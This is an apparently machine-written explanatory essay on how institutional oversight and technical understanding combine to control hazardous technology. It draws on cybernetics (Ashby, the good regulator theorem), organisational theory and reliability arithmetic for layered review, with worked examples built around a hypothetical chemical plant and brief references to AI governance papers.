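# Institutional oversight and technical understanding as means of controlling powerful technology

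## Two ways to keep a technology under control

Societies keep powerful technologies under control by two main means, institutional oversight and technical understanding. Institutional oversight gives people other than the builder or operator the authority to examine the work, challenge it, stop it or punish those responsible. For example, aviation authorities certify new aircraft, nuclear regulators license reactors, and courts fine negligent firms. Technical understanding means knowing how a system works well enough to predict what it will do under conditions not yet seen. For a bridge, this means being able to calculate how it will move in a stronger wind than it has ever faced, not just knowing that it has stood for fifty years.

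Most hazardous industries use both institutional oversight and technical understanding, but it is less clear whether they need both. A regulator who knows little physics might keep a reactor safe through strict rules and a willingness to shut it down, and a firm that understands its product thoroughly might keep it safe with hardly any inspection. Inspection slows work down, and finding out how a system behaves can take longer than building it. Engineers, political scientists and philosophers have argued over the balance between the two since about 1960, at first about automatic machines and nuclear power and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI).

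### Four steps and a deadline

Control is the capacity to detect a serious problem, diagnose it, decide on a response and carry it out in time to change the outcome. Timing matters as much as the four steps, because a correct decision made an hour after an explosion cannot prevent it.

Oversight and understanding contribute unequally to the steps. Detection needs both, because someone must be assigned to look and must know which readings are abnormal. Diagnosis depends almost entirely on understanding, although an overseer can help by forcing an operator to hand over its records. The decision depends mainly on oversight, which settles who may give the order and who answers for it, while understanding helps forecast what each option would do. Intervention needs an order that people obey, a physical means that works, and a safe state, which is a condition such as "switched off" in which the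 system does no serious harm. A chemical reactor may have a safe state, but an aircraft at cruising height must land to reach one.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, defines control in much the same way and divides it into technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. According to the paper, institutional control depends on technical control but is not guaranteed by it, since a working off-switch protects nobody unless someone is in a position to press it. Technical control in this sense is narrower than technical understanding, because a person can have a working off-switch without knowing when to use it. That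 knowledge falls under institutional control, as part of the information decision-makers must have.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for policy and for review after the event. They add that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some control to act through, which in the four-step vocabulary means that detection and diagnosis are of little use without a way to intervene.

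### Two units and one pipe

A hypothetical chemical plant illustrates the division of labour between institutional oversight and technical understanding. The plant has two units, A and B, each running a reaction that gives off heat. A single pipe supplies cooling water to both and can deliver 100 litres a second. Each unit normally draws 45 litres a second, but when its reaction starts to overheat, a valve opens and it draws 70. Once a year, an inspector with the power to close either unit tests each one while the other is shut down. Each unit gets its 70 litres a second, cools as it should, and passes.

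One day A runs hot while B is working normally. Demand rises to 115 litres, more than the pipe can carry, so both units run short. B warms, its reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and its valve opens too. Total demand is now 140 litres, but each unit gets only about 50. A's operators see a hot reactor and request more water. That would be the right response if the fault were confined to A, but here it leaves even less water for B. After ten minutes no amount of water will save either reactor.

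An engineer at the plant noticed the shared pipe during a repair two years earlier, did this arithmetic, and sent it to the plant manager. She cannot stop the plant herself. The manager can, but has two valid certificates and a production target to meet.

The inspector had the authority to intervene, but his tests never produced the dangerous condition, so he could have inspected both units every week and passed them every time. The engineer had diagnosed the problem two years in advance but had no authority to act on it, and a more refined calculation would not have given her any. With her drawing, the inspector would have tested the units together and withheld the certificate. The engineer would have closed one of the units if she had had the authority.

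Two properties of the plant did the damage. Interdependence is a relation in which the state of one part changes what another part does, including through links nobody designed. The plant's designer wanted to save on pipework and never meant A to affect B. Tight coupling is a condition in which a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack or time to interrupt it. The two can come apart: a tank holding 144,000 litres would cover the shortfall of 40 litres a second for an hour, which leaves the units interdependent but gives someone time to think. (The sociologist Charles Perrow later built his theory of "normal accidents" on tight coupling together with interactions that operators cannot foresee.)

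The example is constructed so that neither means works alone. A rule against running the two units together would have prevented the accident without anyone understanding its cause, but it would have halved output. A second pipe would also have prevented it, without any inspector, though someone with authority over the budget would have had to approve the pipe. The example shows that authority and knowledge can both be present and still fail when different people hold them, but evidence is needed to establish how often that happens.

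The same pattern appears in at least one real system. Elliott (2024), a systems engineer and barrister, describes the alarm button that many frail people wear. For help to arrive, the button needs a fresh battery, the dialler needs mains electricity, the telephone line must work, the care office needs power, the carer needs a working mobile phone, the road must be passable and the car must have fuel. The maker is responsible for the button, but nobody is responsible for making sure the person gets help. Elliott concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single part. His list also contains a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. One power cut can disable both the dialler and the care office.

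### Grades of understanding

People can understand the components of a system and still miss how those components affect each other. The inspector knew a great deal about unit A, while the engineer understood how the parts interacted. That kind of understanding is harder to get, partly because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and a hundred have 4,950.

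Even a full list of links may not be enough to predict what a system will do. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one whose many parts "interact in a nonsimple way". Simon argued that someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard in practice to work out what the whole will do. Manheim and Homewood accordingly say that an overseer generally needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, its components, how its subsystems interact, and how it responds to different classes of change.

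Knowledge of outcomes alone is more limited. An insurer may know that plants of a certain type catch fire about once in 400 years of operation without knowing why. That is enough to set a premium, and it can be enough to act on. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But such knowledge is reliable only while conditions resemble those in the record, so strictly it falls short of technical understanding, which must also cover conditions nobody has met yet. Knowledge of outcomes also requires a record, which a new technology may not have.

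### Forms of oversight

In internal review, colleagues who did not build a system examine it. They see the most, and see it earliest, but they share an employer with the people whose work they question. Outside auditors are more independent but have less access, since they usually see only what the client shows them. Many can publish a criticism but do nothing further. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe independent evaluators of AI as able to look and warn but not to stop anything.

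Licensing puts the burden of proof on the operator, which may not start until it has persuaded the licensing body. That body therefore has the most leverage before operation begins, when everyone knows least about how the technology will behave. This difficulty is usually called Collingridge's dilemma.

The power to stop a running system is the strongest form of oversight and the easiest to overrate. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as unproven. The person who holds the power may also have too little information to use it well. Manheim and Homewood warn about the "human in the loop", a person whose approval an automated process requires at some point. If the designers never meant that person to exercise judgement, the approval is a formality. A plant that relies on such approval formally has the power to stop, but it has lost two of the four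 steps, detection and diagnosis, and the other two depend on them.

### How the question arose

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the case for understanding in a lecture at the end of 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people can probably understand any machine they make eventually. But he worried that a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, when criticism is too late to matter. He therefore argued that understanding has to develop in step with performance.

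Wiener's most useful comparison comes from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves and, unlike a paralysed patient, can move. He still falls over, because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may be able to turn it off but not learn in time that he should. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a programmer has set for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before discovering that he should have stopped six months earlier.

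Wiener's other evidence is weaker. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs of the time could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' fully effective control. But a programmer who lost at checkers could still unplug the machine, and a delay in doing so would have done no harm. The example supports his claim that people can fail to predict what their machines will do, but doesn't show that they can fail to restrain them.

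Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, focused on institutional oversight. In 1972 he described nuclear power as a "Faustian bargain" in which society gets abundant energy but needs more vigilant and longer-lasting institutions than people were used to. He later restated this argument and gave reasons for it in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978). A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, and a reactor of that size will still contain as much in 500 years. Better engineering lowers the chance of an accident in each reactor, but the total risk grows with the number of reactors. Weinberg used an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years, which he thought acceptable, but 10,000 reactors would have one every two years.

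Technical improvement would therefore have to keep pace with growth, and people who knew how to handle radioactivity would be needed indefinitely. Weinberg pointed to the Dutch dikes, which he said dedicated professionals had maintained for about a thousand years. He proposed gathering reactors on a small number of very large permanent sites, where strong staffs and a settled tradition could form. He admitted that nobody can guarantee an institution's survival, and recalled that Hitler had also planned for a thousand years. The dikes are too favorable an example, because anyone who looks for old institutions finds the ones that survived. Even the dikes failed in 1953, when more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands died. Weinberg concluded that "neither technology alone nor social engineering alone" would be enough.

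In *Organized social complexity* (La Porte, 1975), a volume he edited, the political scientist Todd La Porte asked whether institutions could understand what they were supposed to manage. He and his contributors argued that social systems had come to connect so many groups that accepted concepts no longer described them. *Organized complexity*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations (UIA), defines organised complexity as lying between two other cases. An analyst can take a simple system apart and add up the effects of its pieces. A gas has so many particles that statistics can describe the whole without following any one of them. A system of organised complexity has too many links for the first method and too much structure for the second. La Porte's volume also assessed government planning and systems analysis, the methods officials relied on for control.

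In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner questioned the assumptions that people know best what they have made and that they firmly control it. Part of his argument concerns what he called a "chain of reciprocal dependency" (quoted in The Society Pages). A car needs roads, fuel and traffic control, and each of these needs its own suppliers and administrators. People commit themselves to such networks gradually and notice late how hard it has become to withdraw. On this view, both technical understanding and institutional oversight weaken as a technology spreads. The chain grows too large for anyone to understand, and the legal power to stop the technology remains but becomes harder to use.

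These four works offer arguments and examples. None compares accident rates under more and less oversight, or under better and worse understanding, so they leave open how oversight and understanding combine.

### Three hypotheses

Oversight and understanding might be substitutes, so that a society strong in one needs less of the other. They might be complements, each more useful when the other is present. Or they might interfere with each other.

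Suppose that plants of a certain kind have 100 accidents a decade when both oversight and understanding are poor, and 70 when only one is good. If each prevents 30 per cent of the accidents that remain with the other in place, plants with both will have 49. A figure close to 70 would suggest that the two are substitutes, because they would be preventing mostly the same accidents. A figure well below 49 would suggest that they are complements. A figure above 70 would mean that adding the second had done harm. The plant with the shared pipe is the extreme case of complements, since neither oversight nor understanding prevents the accident alone, but the two together do.

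If fields stayed safe for a long time even though either their oversight or their technical understanding was plainly weak, that would suggest one can substitute for the other. It would be evidence that each makes the other more effective if investigators kept finding that people who knew about a problem lacked the power to act, while those with the power didn't know about it, or if inspectors caught more faults after learning how the parts interact, with no change in their powers.

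Institutional oversight and technical understanding may interfere with each other in several ways. Overseers who must learn the technology from the firms they oversee may come to rely on those firms' judgement, a form of regulatory capture. Staff who fear punishment may stop reporting small failures, so engineers lose data they learn from. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check after them. Good evidence of interference would be a fall in reports after penalties rise, or a fall in the number of faults each reviewer finds as more reviewers are added.

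Simple comparisons between plants can mislead about the effects of oversight and technical understanding. Regulators tend to send more inspectors where the danger is greater, which makes inspection look harmful. Accident investigators study failures and rarely see the disasters that people prevented. Experiments that assign oversight or knowledge at random avoid both problems, but nobody can run them on a working reactor.

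## Does control require a model of the system?

A mathematical proof could settle part of the matter without comparing any plants. If nobody could control a system without a model of it, oversight could never replace technical understanding, however strict the inspectors were. Two results from cybernetics appear to point that way. The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses, and many people read the good regulator theorem as proof that the best regulators contain a model of whatever they regulate. (A regulator in this sense is anything that counteracts disturbances, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a government agency.)

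### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance. The regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table known to both players gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the outcome the same every time, or at least within an acceptable range.

Suppose disturbances heat a tank by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 11, and a cooler has three settings, which remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees. This table gives the net rise in temperature for the first six of the 12 disturbances, with the operator's best choices in bold.

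| Heating | Remove 0 | Remove 1 | Remove 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |

If the operator continues in the same way, the 12 disturbances end in four outcomes, which are rises of 0, 3, 6 and 9 degrees. No other choice of settings can reduce the number below four, because under any one setting every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Two disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome only if the operator answers them with different settings. With three settings, at most three disturbances can share an outcome, and 12 divided by three is four. In general, *r* disturbances met by *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

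Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In bits, the minimum here is 3.58 minus 1.58, or 2, which again means four outcomes. The law is a mathematical fact about tables and does not depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it.

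The same limit applies to information. Ashby set his readers an exercise about a general who faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. This is less than 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation. Even perfect intelligence would not be enough, because he can dictate only 500 bits of orders a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day. A small inspectorate facing a large industry is also limited in how much information it can receive and how many orders it can give, and new legal powers do not raise either limit.

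The law counts outcomes without regard to whether they do any harm. If the tank can tolerate a rise of 9 degrees, the operator can leave the cooler on its highest setting without checking it. All 12 outcomes are still possible, but none is harmful. The law also assumes that the regulator knows the table. An operator with plenty of settings but the wrong table will choose badly, and counting settings cannot show how much he needs to know.

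### The good regulator theorem

Ashby returned to the question of knowledge with Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that regulating a system requires making a model of it, a step previously considered optional.

Their setting has three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's action, and *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine. Each state of the system has a fixed probability, and the regulator's behaviour consists of a probability for each action given each state. Success means making the entropy of *Z* as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

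*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy of the outcomes is zero when the same outcome always occurs and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. According to Conant and Ashby's theorem, the simplest regulator that reaches the lowest possible entropy takes one definite action for each state of the system. Its action *R* is a function of the system's state *S*, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

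An example shows the steps of the proof. Suppose a system is hot or cold with equal probability. When it is cold, the regulator always brings it to a normal temperature. When it is hot, the regulator either cools it to normal or leaves it hot, with equal probability. The outcome is then normal three times in four, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, and here a regulator that always cools the hot system reduces it to zero. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy never responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes. It might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, such as opening one of two identical valves. But it could always open the same valve without affecting the outcome, and making the same simplification in every state leaves one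 action for each state.

### What the proof does not cover

Conant and Ashby prove their claim only for the simplest good regulators, although their title refers to every good regulator. They admit that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call these unnecessarily complex. The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper in 2016 but could find no clear statement of its hypotheses or conclusion, and he proved his own version of what he took to be its core. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, showed in 2021 how little the original proof establishes. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree with both that the paper does not prove the claim in its title.

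A bigger problem is that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model allows a function that takes the same value everywhere. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putt. A golfer who always putts at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and that constant angle counts as a function of the hole's location. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the golfer is therefore a model of the hole's location, despite carrying no information about it.

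Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a controller that reliably blew up the two-unit plant every day would score perfectly. Thobani relays a possible defence, which is that Conant and Ashby may have thought holding the outcome steady was the hard part and where to hold it was a matter of choice. Wentworth showed how to restate the problem of getting good outcomes as one of lowering entropy, but he conceded that the original proof does not work for the restated version.

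The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, which overseers can seldom do. The inspector in the earlier example saw each unit only while the other was shut down.

Wentworth's repair deals with this last weakness and gives the word "model" more content. His regulator first receives evidence about the system and may store a summary of it, as short as possible. It later receives a message that determines its task, and it must act on the summary and the message alone. Suppose the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. Then the shortest summary that still permits the best action every time is equivalent to a full list of the system's possible states with the probability of each given the evidence, which most people would call a model.

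How much of a model overseers need depends on how varied the decisions they may face are. For example, an inspector might visit a plant in January and have to decide in July what to do about an emergency. If only one kind of emergency can happen, she needs to remember only one instruction, but if almost anything can happen, she needs to remember everything her visit revealed about the plant.

### Doorstops and detectives

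Virgo and colleagues changed what it means to have a model so that they could prove a theorem that holds for every good regulator. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in steps. Certain combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside.

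Their proof assigns a belief to each of the agent's internal states. An observer treats the agent as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can be paired with its current internal state in that set. Since the pair never leaves the set, the belief is still true after the next step, and the observer can treat the agent as having updated it correctly. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model depends on the observer's interpretation as much as on the machine.

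The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere it ought to be. The theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence as she eliminates suspects. Conant and Ashby had concluded that a designer may as well begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a doorstop works even though its model is trivial.

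Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. Suppose a device must completely cancel a steady hum and can detect only what remains of it. Once the hum is cancelled, the device detects nothing, so it must keep producing the cancelling signal without any input. Any device that does this must contain a part that oscillates at the hum's frequency, and that part is a model of the hum. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) spells out the strong assumptions behind the principle. One is that the controller does not influence the source of the disturbances, which is true of a hum but not of a company that studies its regulator and changes its behaviour in response.

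Thobani argues that even the general form of this principle counts too many things as models. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring tracks the height of the ground closely enough to meet the formal conditions, but nobody can use the spring to predict the height of the ground ahead. He suggests that a genuine model must make predictions that someone can act on. Having such a model is close to having technical understanding, and none of these theorems shows that every successful regulator has one.

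The understanding also does not have to belong to the person or device in charge at the time. In the two-unit plant, a switch that closed both units whenever the flow in the shared pipe reached 100 litres a second would have prevented the accident without containing a model of the plant. But someone would have had to know to put a meter on that pipe.

### A stop that needs no diagnosis

Ashby's limit of four outcomes assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose the tank also has an "off" switch that leaves it cold and harmless whatever the disturbance. The table gains a fourth column in which every entry is the same. The operator can now respond to all 12 disturbances by switching the tank off, and the outcome will always be the same.

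Ashby allowed for cases in which one response produces the same outcome for several disturbances. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/*kc* if each response produces the same outcome for *k* disturbances at a time. If a single response produces the same outcome for all 12 of 12 disturbances, the minimum is one. His biological example is the tortoise, whose shell protects it against both blows and bites. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust differently. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, calls protection like the shell's buffering and subtracts it from the variety that the regulator must deal with.

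An overseer with only a crude understanding of the system can therefore succeed if she can put it into a safe state in time. She still has to detect that something is wrong, but she doesn't have to diagnose the fault, which is the step that depends most on understanding. In the two-unit plant, an inspector who did not know about the shared pipe could have prevented the accident by closing both units within ten minutes of the first alarm, provided that closing them stopped the reactions.

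An overseer who cannot tell danger from harmless oddities will stop a plant more often than necessary, which reduces its output. Suppose the plant is in real danger once in ten years, and she stops it for a day ten times a year. Then 99 of every 100 stops are needless, and the plant loses nearly 3 per cent of its production. A better-informed overseer could avoid most of those stops. Oversight does substitute for understanding here, and the lost production can be calculated, but a manager losing that much output will press her to stop the plant less often.

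The substitution fails if the stop does not have the same result every time. Suppose each closed unit still needed 60 litres of cooling water a second for an hour, much as the Three Mile Island reactor still produced heat after shutdown. Together the two units would need 120 litres a second from a pipe that carries 100, so closing them would lead to the same accident. The inspector would then need the engineer's drawing. Whether a state is safe is therefore a technical question, though a narrower one than how the plant behaves across its whole range. Someone must thoroughly understand that one state and every way the plant can reach it.

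### When partial understanding is enough

Many systems can't easily be switched off, so their overseers have to act while the system keeps running. They can still manage with partial understanding if the system divides into parts that affect each other weakly. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so someone studying one part needs only a few totals or averages from the rest.

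Simon's example is an insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, and a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, less than 2 per cent of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with 93 per cent of the difference between the rooms. Someone in charge of one room can ignore the others for that hour. Over a day she has to take account of them, but she needs only the average temperature of each room, not a reading from every cubicle.

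A system of a hundred parts has 4,950 pairwise relations for an analyst to study. If the parts form ten groups of ten, the analyst has only 495 to study, 450 between parts in the same group and 45 between groups.

But a system can be nearly decomposable under some conditions and not under others. In normal operation, the plant's two units had no effect on each other, so the inspector could judge the plant correctly by testing them one at a time. When unit A overheated, the two began to affect each other. An overseer who relies on separate inspections therefore needs to know how far conditions can change before the parts start to interact, which he cannot learn by testing each part separately.

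Overseers can also use their authority to make a system easier to understand by requiring separation in advance. For example, a licensing body could require a second pipe or a reserve tank, and then inspect each unit with much more confidence.

Simon thought that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts might largely escape our observation and understanding, because predicting them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He also noted that systems that divide neatly into parts may seem common partly because they are the ones we can study.

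### Institutions in place of understanding

Some social scientists assume that nobody will ever fully understand the systems that matter most, and ask how institutions can cope without that understanding. The economist Friedrich von Hayek argued in his 1974 Nobel lecture that the outcome of a process like a market depends on the circumstances of so many individuals that hardly anyone could ever know or measure them all. He thought science could still predict patterns. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes a passage in which he describes the aim as explaining "the appearance of certain patterns or orders" rather than individual events.

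Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two obstacles to exact prediction in Hayek's account. Data may be missing, or a theory of a complex system may leave out so much that even complete data would not produce an exact prediction. More measurement helps only with missing data. An engineer who knows from experience that plants with shared services tend to fail in clusters, but cannot say which plant will fail or when, is in the position Hayek describes. Her knowledge would justify a rule about shared services, but not a schedule of inspections that would catch the next failure.

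Hayek concluded that people should rely on arrangements, such as markets, that use knowledge no single person holds. Ashby's example of the general partly supports this with arithmetic, since a thousand people who each deal with what is in front of them can respond to far more than one commander can. But Hayek was writing about economies, which are made up of people with their own plans. His argument applies better to the organisations that build and run a reactor than to the reactor's core, because the core's parts have no private knowledge to contribute and engineers can measure many of them as often as they like.

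The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that government officials cannot compare all possible policies by all their consequences, and do not try. They consider a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, take a small step, see what happens and correct it. *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) added the idea of mutual adjustment. Each agency, firm or pressure group looks after its own concerns and reacts to what the others do, so together they can take account of many consequences although none sees the whole.

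Mutual adjustment works when the affected party notices the effect and can object in time. If unit B's operators had seen their water pressure dip a little every week, they would have complained, and the two teams might have agreed on a second pipe without anyone calculating the worst case. But the pipe had no effect on them until the day it failed, so nobody had a grievance that could have prompted the teams to adjust.

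Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist, applied this way of thinking to dangerous technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with and recover from dangers once they appear. People fear many dangers that never arrive and fail to foresee some that do. A defence built for one danger is usually no use against another, but money, spare capacity and skilled people help against most. He also argued that a society that requires a guarantee against error before any trial gives up the safety improvements that new technologies bring. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know an effective remedy.

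Suppose that 100 hazards are possible, that three of them will occur, and that nobody knows which three. Preventing each one costs 1 unit, so preventing them all costs 100. A general emergency service costs 20 and cuts the damage from each hazard from 15 units to 5. Relying on the service costs 20 plus three times 5, or 35 in total. Resilience is much cheaper than prevention here, but only because nobody knows which hazards will occur. If people knew, they could prevent those three for 3 units.

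### Errors that nobody survives

These calculations assume that society survives the damage and can pay for it. If one of the 100 hazards would destroy the society along with its emergency service, savings on the other 99 could not make up for the loss, and no one would be left to learn by trial and error.

Repetition makes the problem worse. An activity with a 1 per cent chance of ruin each time has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 repetitions. It also has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the first ten, so the people running it will probably have a perfect record at that point. If there are no smaller warnings, they can learn almost nothing about the danger from that record, and because the harm is irreversible, they have to rely on calculation alone.

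Trial and error can also fail when an error is survivable in principle but its effects appear too late, as they did for Wiener's bottle manufacturer. Lindblom's small steps are safe only if the results of one step are known before the next few are taken. A technology that spreads faster than its effects appear does not meet that condition.

Resilience still makes sense for the other 99 hazards. The sensible course in the example is to spend 1 unit on preventing the fatal hazard and rely on the emergency service for the rest, at a total cost of about 36, but someone must first know which hazard is fatal. Institutions that learn from their mistakes don't need a detailed model of most of what they oversee, as long as somebody understands the system well enough to tell them which mistakes they could not recover from.

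## What layers of review can and cannot catch

When a mistake could be irreversible, institutions usually have several people review a decision before anyone acts on it. Each reviewer may notice something the others missed, but an extra review adds less when the reviewers tend to miss the same things. Every review also creates another chance for someone to stop a safe project.

### The case for duplication

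The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping checks in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when many administrative reformers treated duplication between offices as waste. He took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had wanted to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) sets out the arithmetic that made redundancy attractive to engineers. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and a second part has the same chance and fails independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

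Landau thought the same held for organisations. In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), he argues that each added part multiplies reliability, so the cost of safety may be quite manageable. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his point that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. For example, an agency with a single source of information cannot check it against another.

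Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, notes that engineers can in theory build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable components, but only with an infinite number of them. Even unlimited free staff would not make an organisation infallible, because people distort information when they pass it on.

### Two kinds of error

Reviewers can approve a dangerous design or reject a safe one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both errors and applies it to NASA. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the trade-off between these errors in choosing projects, and includes the cost of review.

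In the simplest hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz describe, a project needs every reviewer's approval. In a polyarchy, it needs only one. Engineers would call these arrangements series and parallel. Suppose each reviewer misses a fraction *m* of dangerous designs and wrongly stops a fraction *f* of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If all *n* reviewers must approve, they let through *m*ⁿ of the dangerous designs and stop 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of the safe ones. If one approval is enough, the figures are 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ and *f*ⁿ. With *m* at 10 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, three reviewers who must all approve let through 0.1 per cent of dangerous designs and stop about 14.3 per cent of safe ones. If only one must approve, they let through 27.1 per cent of dangerous designs and stop about 0.01 per cent of safe ones.

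| Approvals needed | Dangerous designs approved | Safe designs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.01% |

No approval rule is best at both stopping dangerous designs and passing safe ones. Sah gives a formula for how many approvals a committee should require. In effect, the committee approves a project once it has enough votes for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. Suppose one design in ten is dangerous. Requiring three approvals instead of two is then worthwhile only if a dangerous design that gets through does more than 45 times as much harm as a safe design does good. That may well be true of a reactor, but it would be true of few kitchen appliances.

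Strict review is especially hard on unfamiliar ideas, because reviewers have few past cases to judge them by. Sah's examples are the photocopier, whose market almost every major office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see, and the Black–Scholes paper on pricing financial options, which two journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision. If a single company or journal had been the only judge, either idea might have been abandoned. Inventors who expect rejection may also stop proposing such ideas. But second chances are low-risk only when a bad project hurts mainly the people who back it. If a reactor needed a licence from just one of three regulators, its builder could apply to each in turn, and the neighbours would be exposed to whatever risk the most lenient regulator accepted.

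### Blind spots that reviewers share

The figure of 0.1 per cent depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same manual. Then 5 per cent of dangerous designs will get past them however many reviewers there are. In general, if a share *s* of each reviewer's misses comes from the common blind spot, *n* reviewers who must all approve let through

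*sm* + (1 − *sm*)*q*ⁿ, where *q* = (*m* − *sm*)/(1 − *sm*)

Here *q*, the chance that a reviewer misses a dangerous design outside the blind spot, is about 5.3 per cent. Three reviewers let through 5.01 per cent of dangerous designs, 50 times as many as independent reviewers would.

| Reviewers | Dangerous approved, independent errors | Dangerous approved, shared blind spot | Safe stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
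| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% | 18.5% |

The last column assumes that reviewers still wrongly stop safe designs independently of one another. If so, and if one design in ten is dangerous, the fourth reviewer stops about 3,000 more safe designs for each additional dangerous one she catches.

Suppose one of the three reviewers is replaced by someone with a different kind of knowledge. She also misses 10 per cent of dangerous designs, but her misses are unrelated to the blind spot. The other two let through 5.26 per cent of dangerous designs, and she catches nine-tenths of those, which leaves 0.53 per cent. No more safe designs are rejected than before. Even if she missed 30 per cent of dangerous designs, only 1.6 per cent would get through. In the plant with the shared pipe, the engineer would have been this kind of reviewer,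 unlike a second inspector who also tested one unit at a time.

A shared blind spot also weakens the case for unanimity. With the blind spot, requiring two approvals out of three lets through 5.8 per cent of dangerous designs, only slightly more than the 5 per cent under unanimity. Requiring the third approval is worthwhile only if a dangerous design does about 160 times as much harm as a safe one does good, compared with 45 times when errors are independent.

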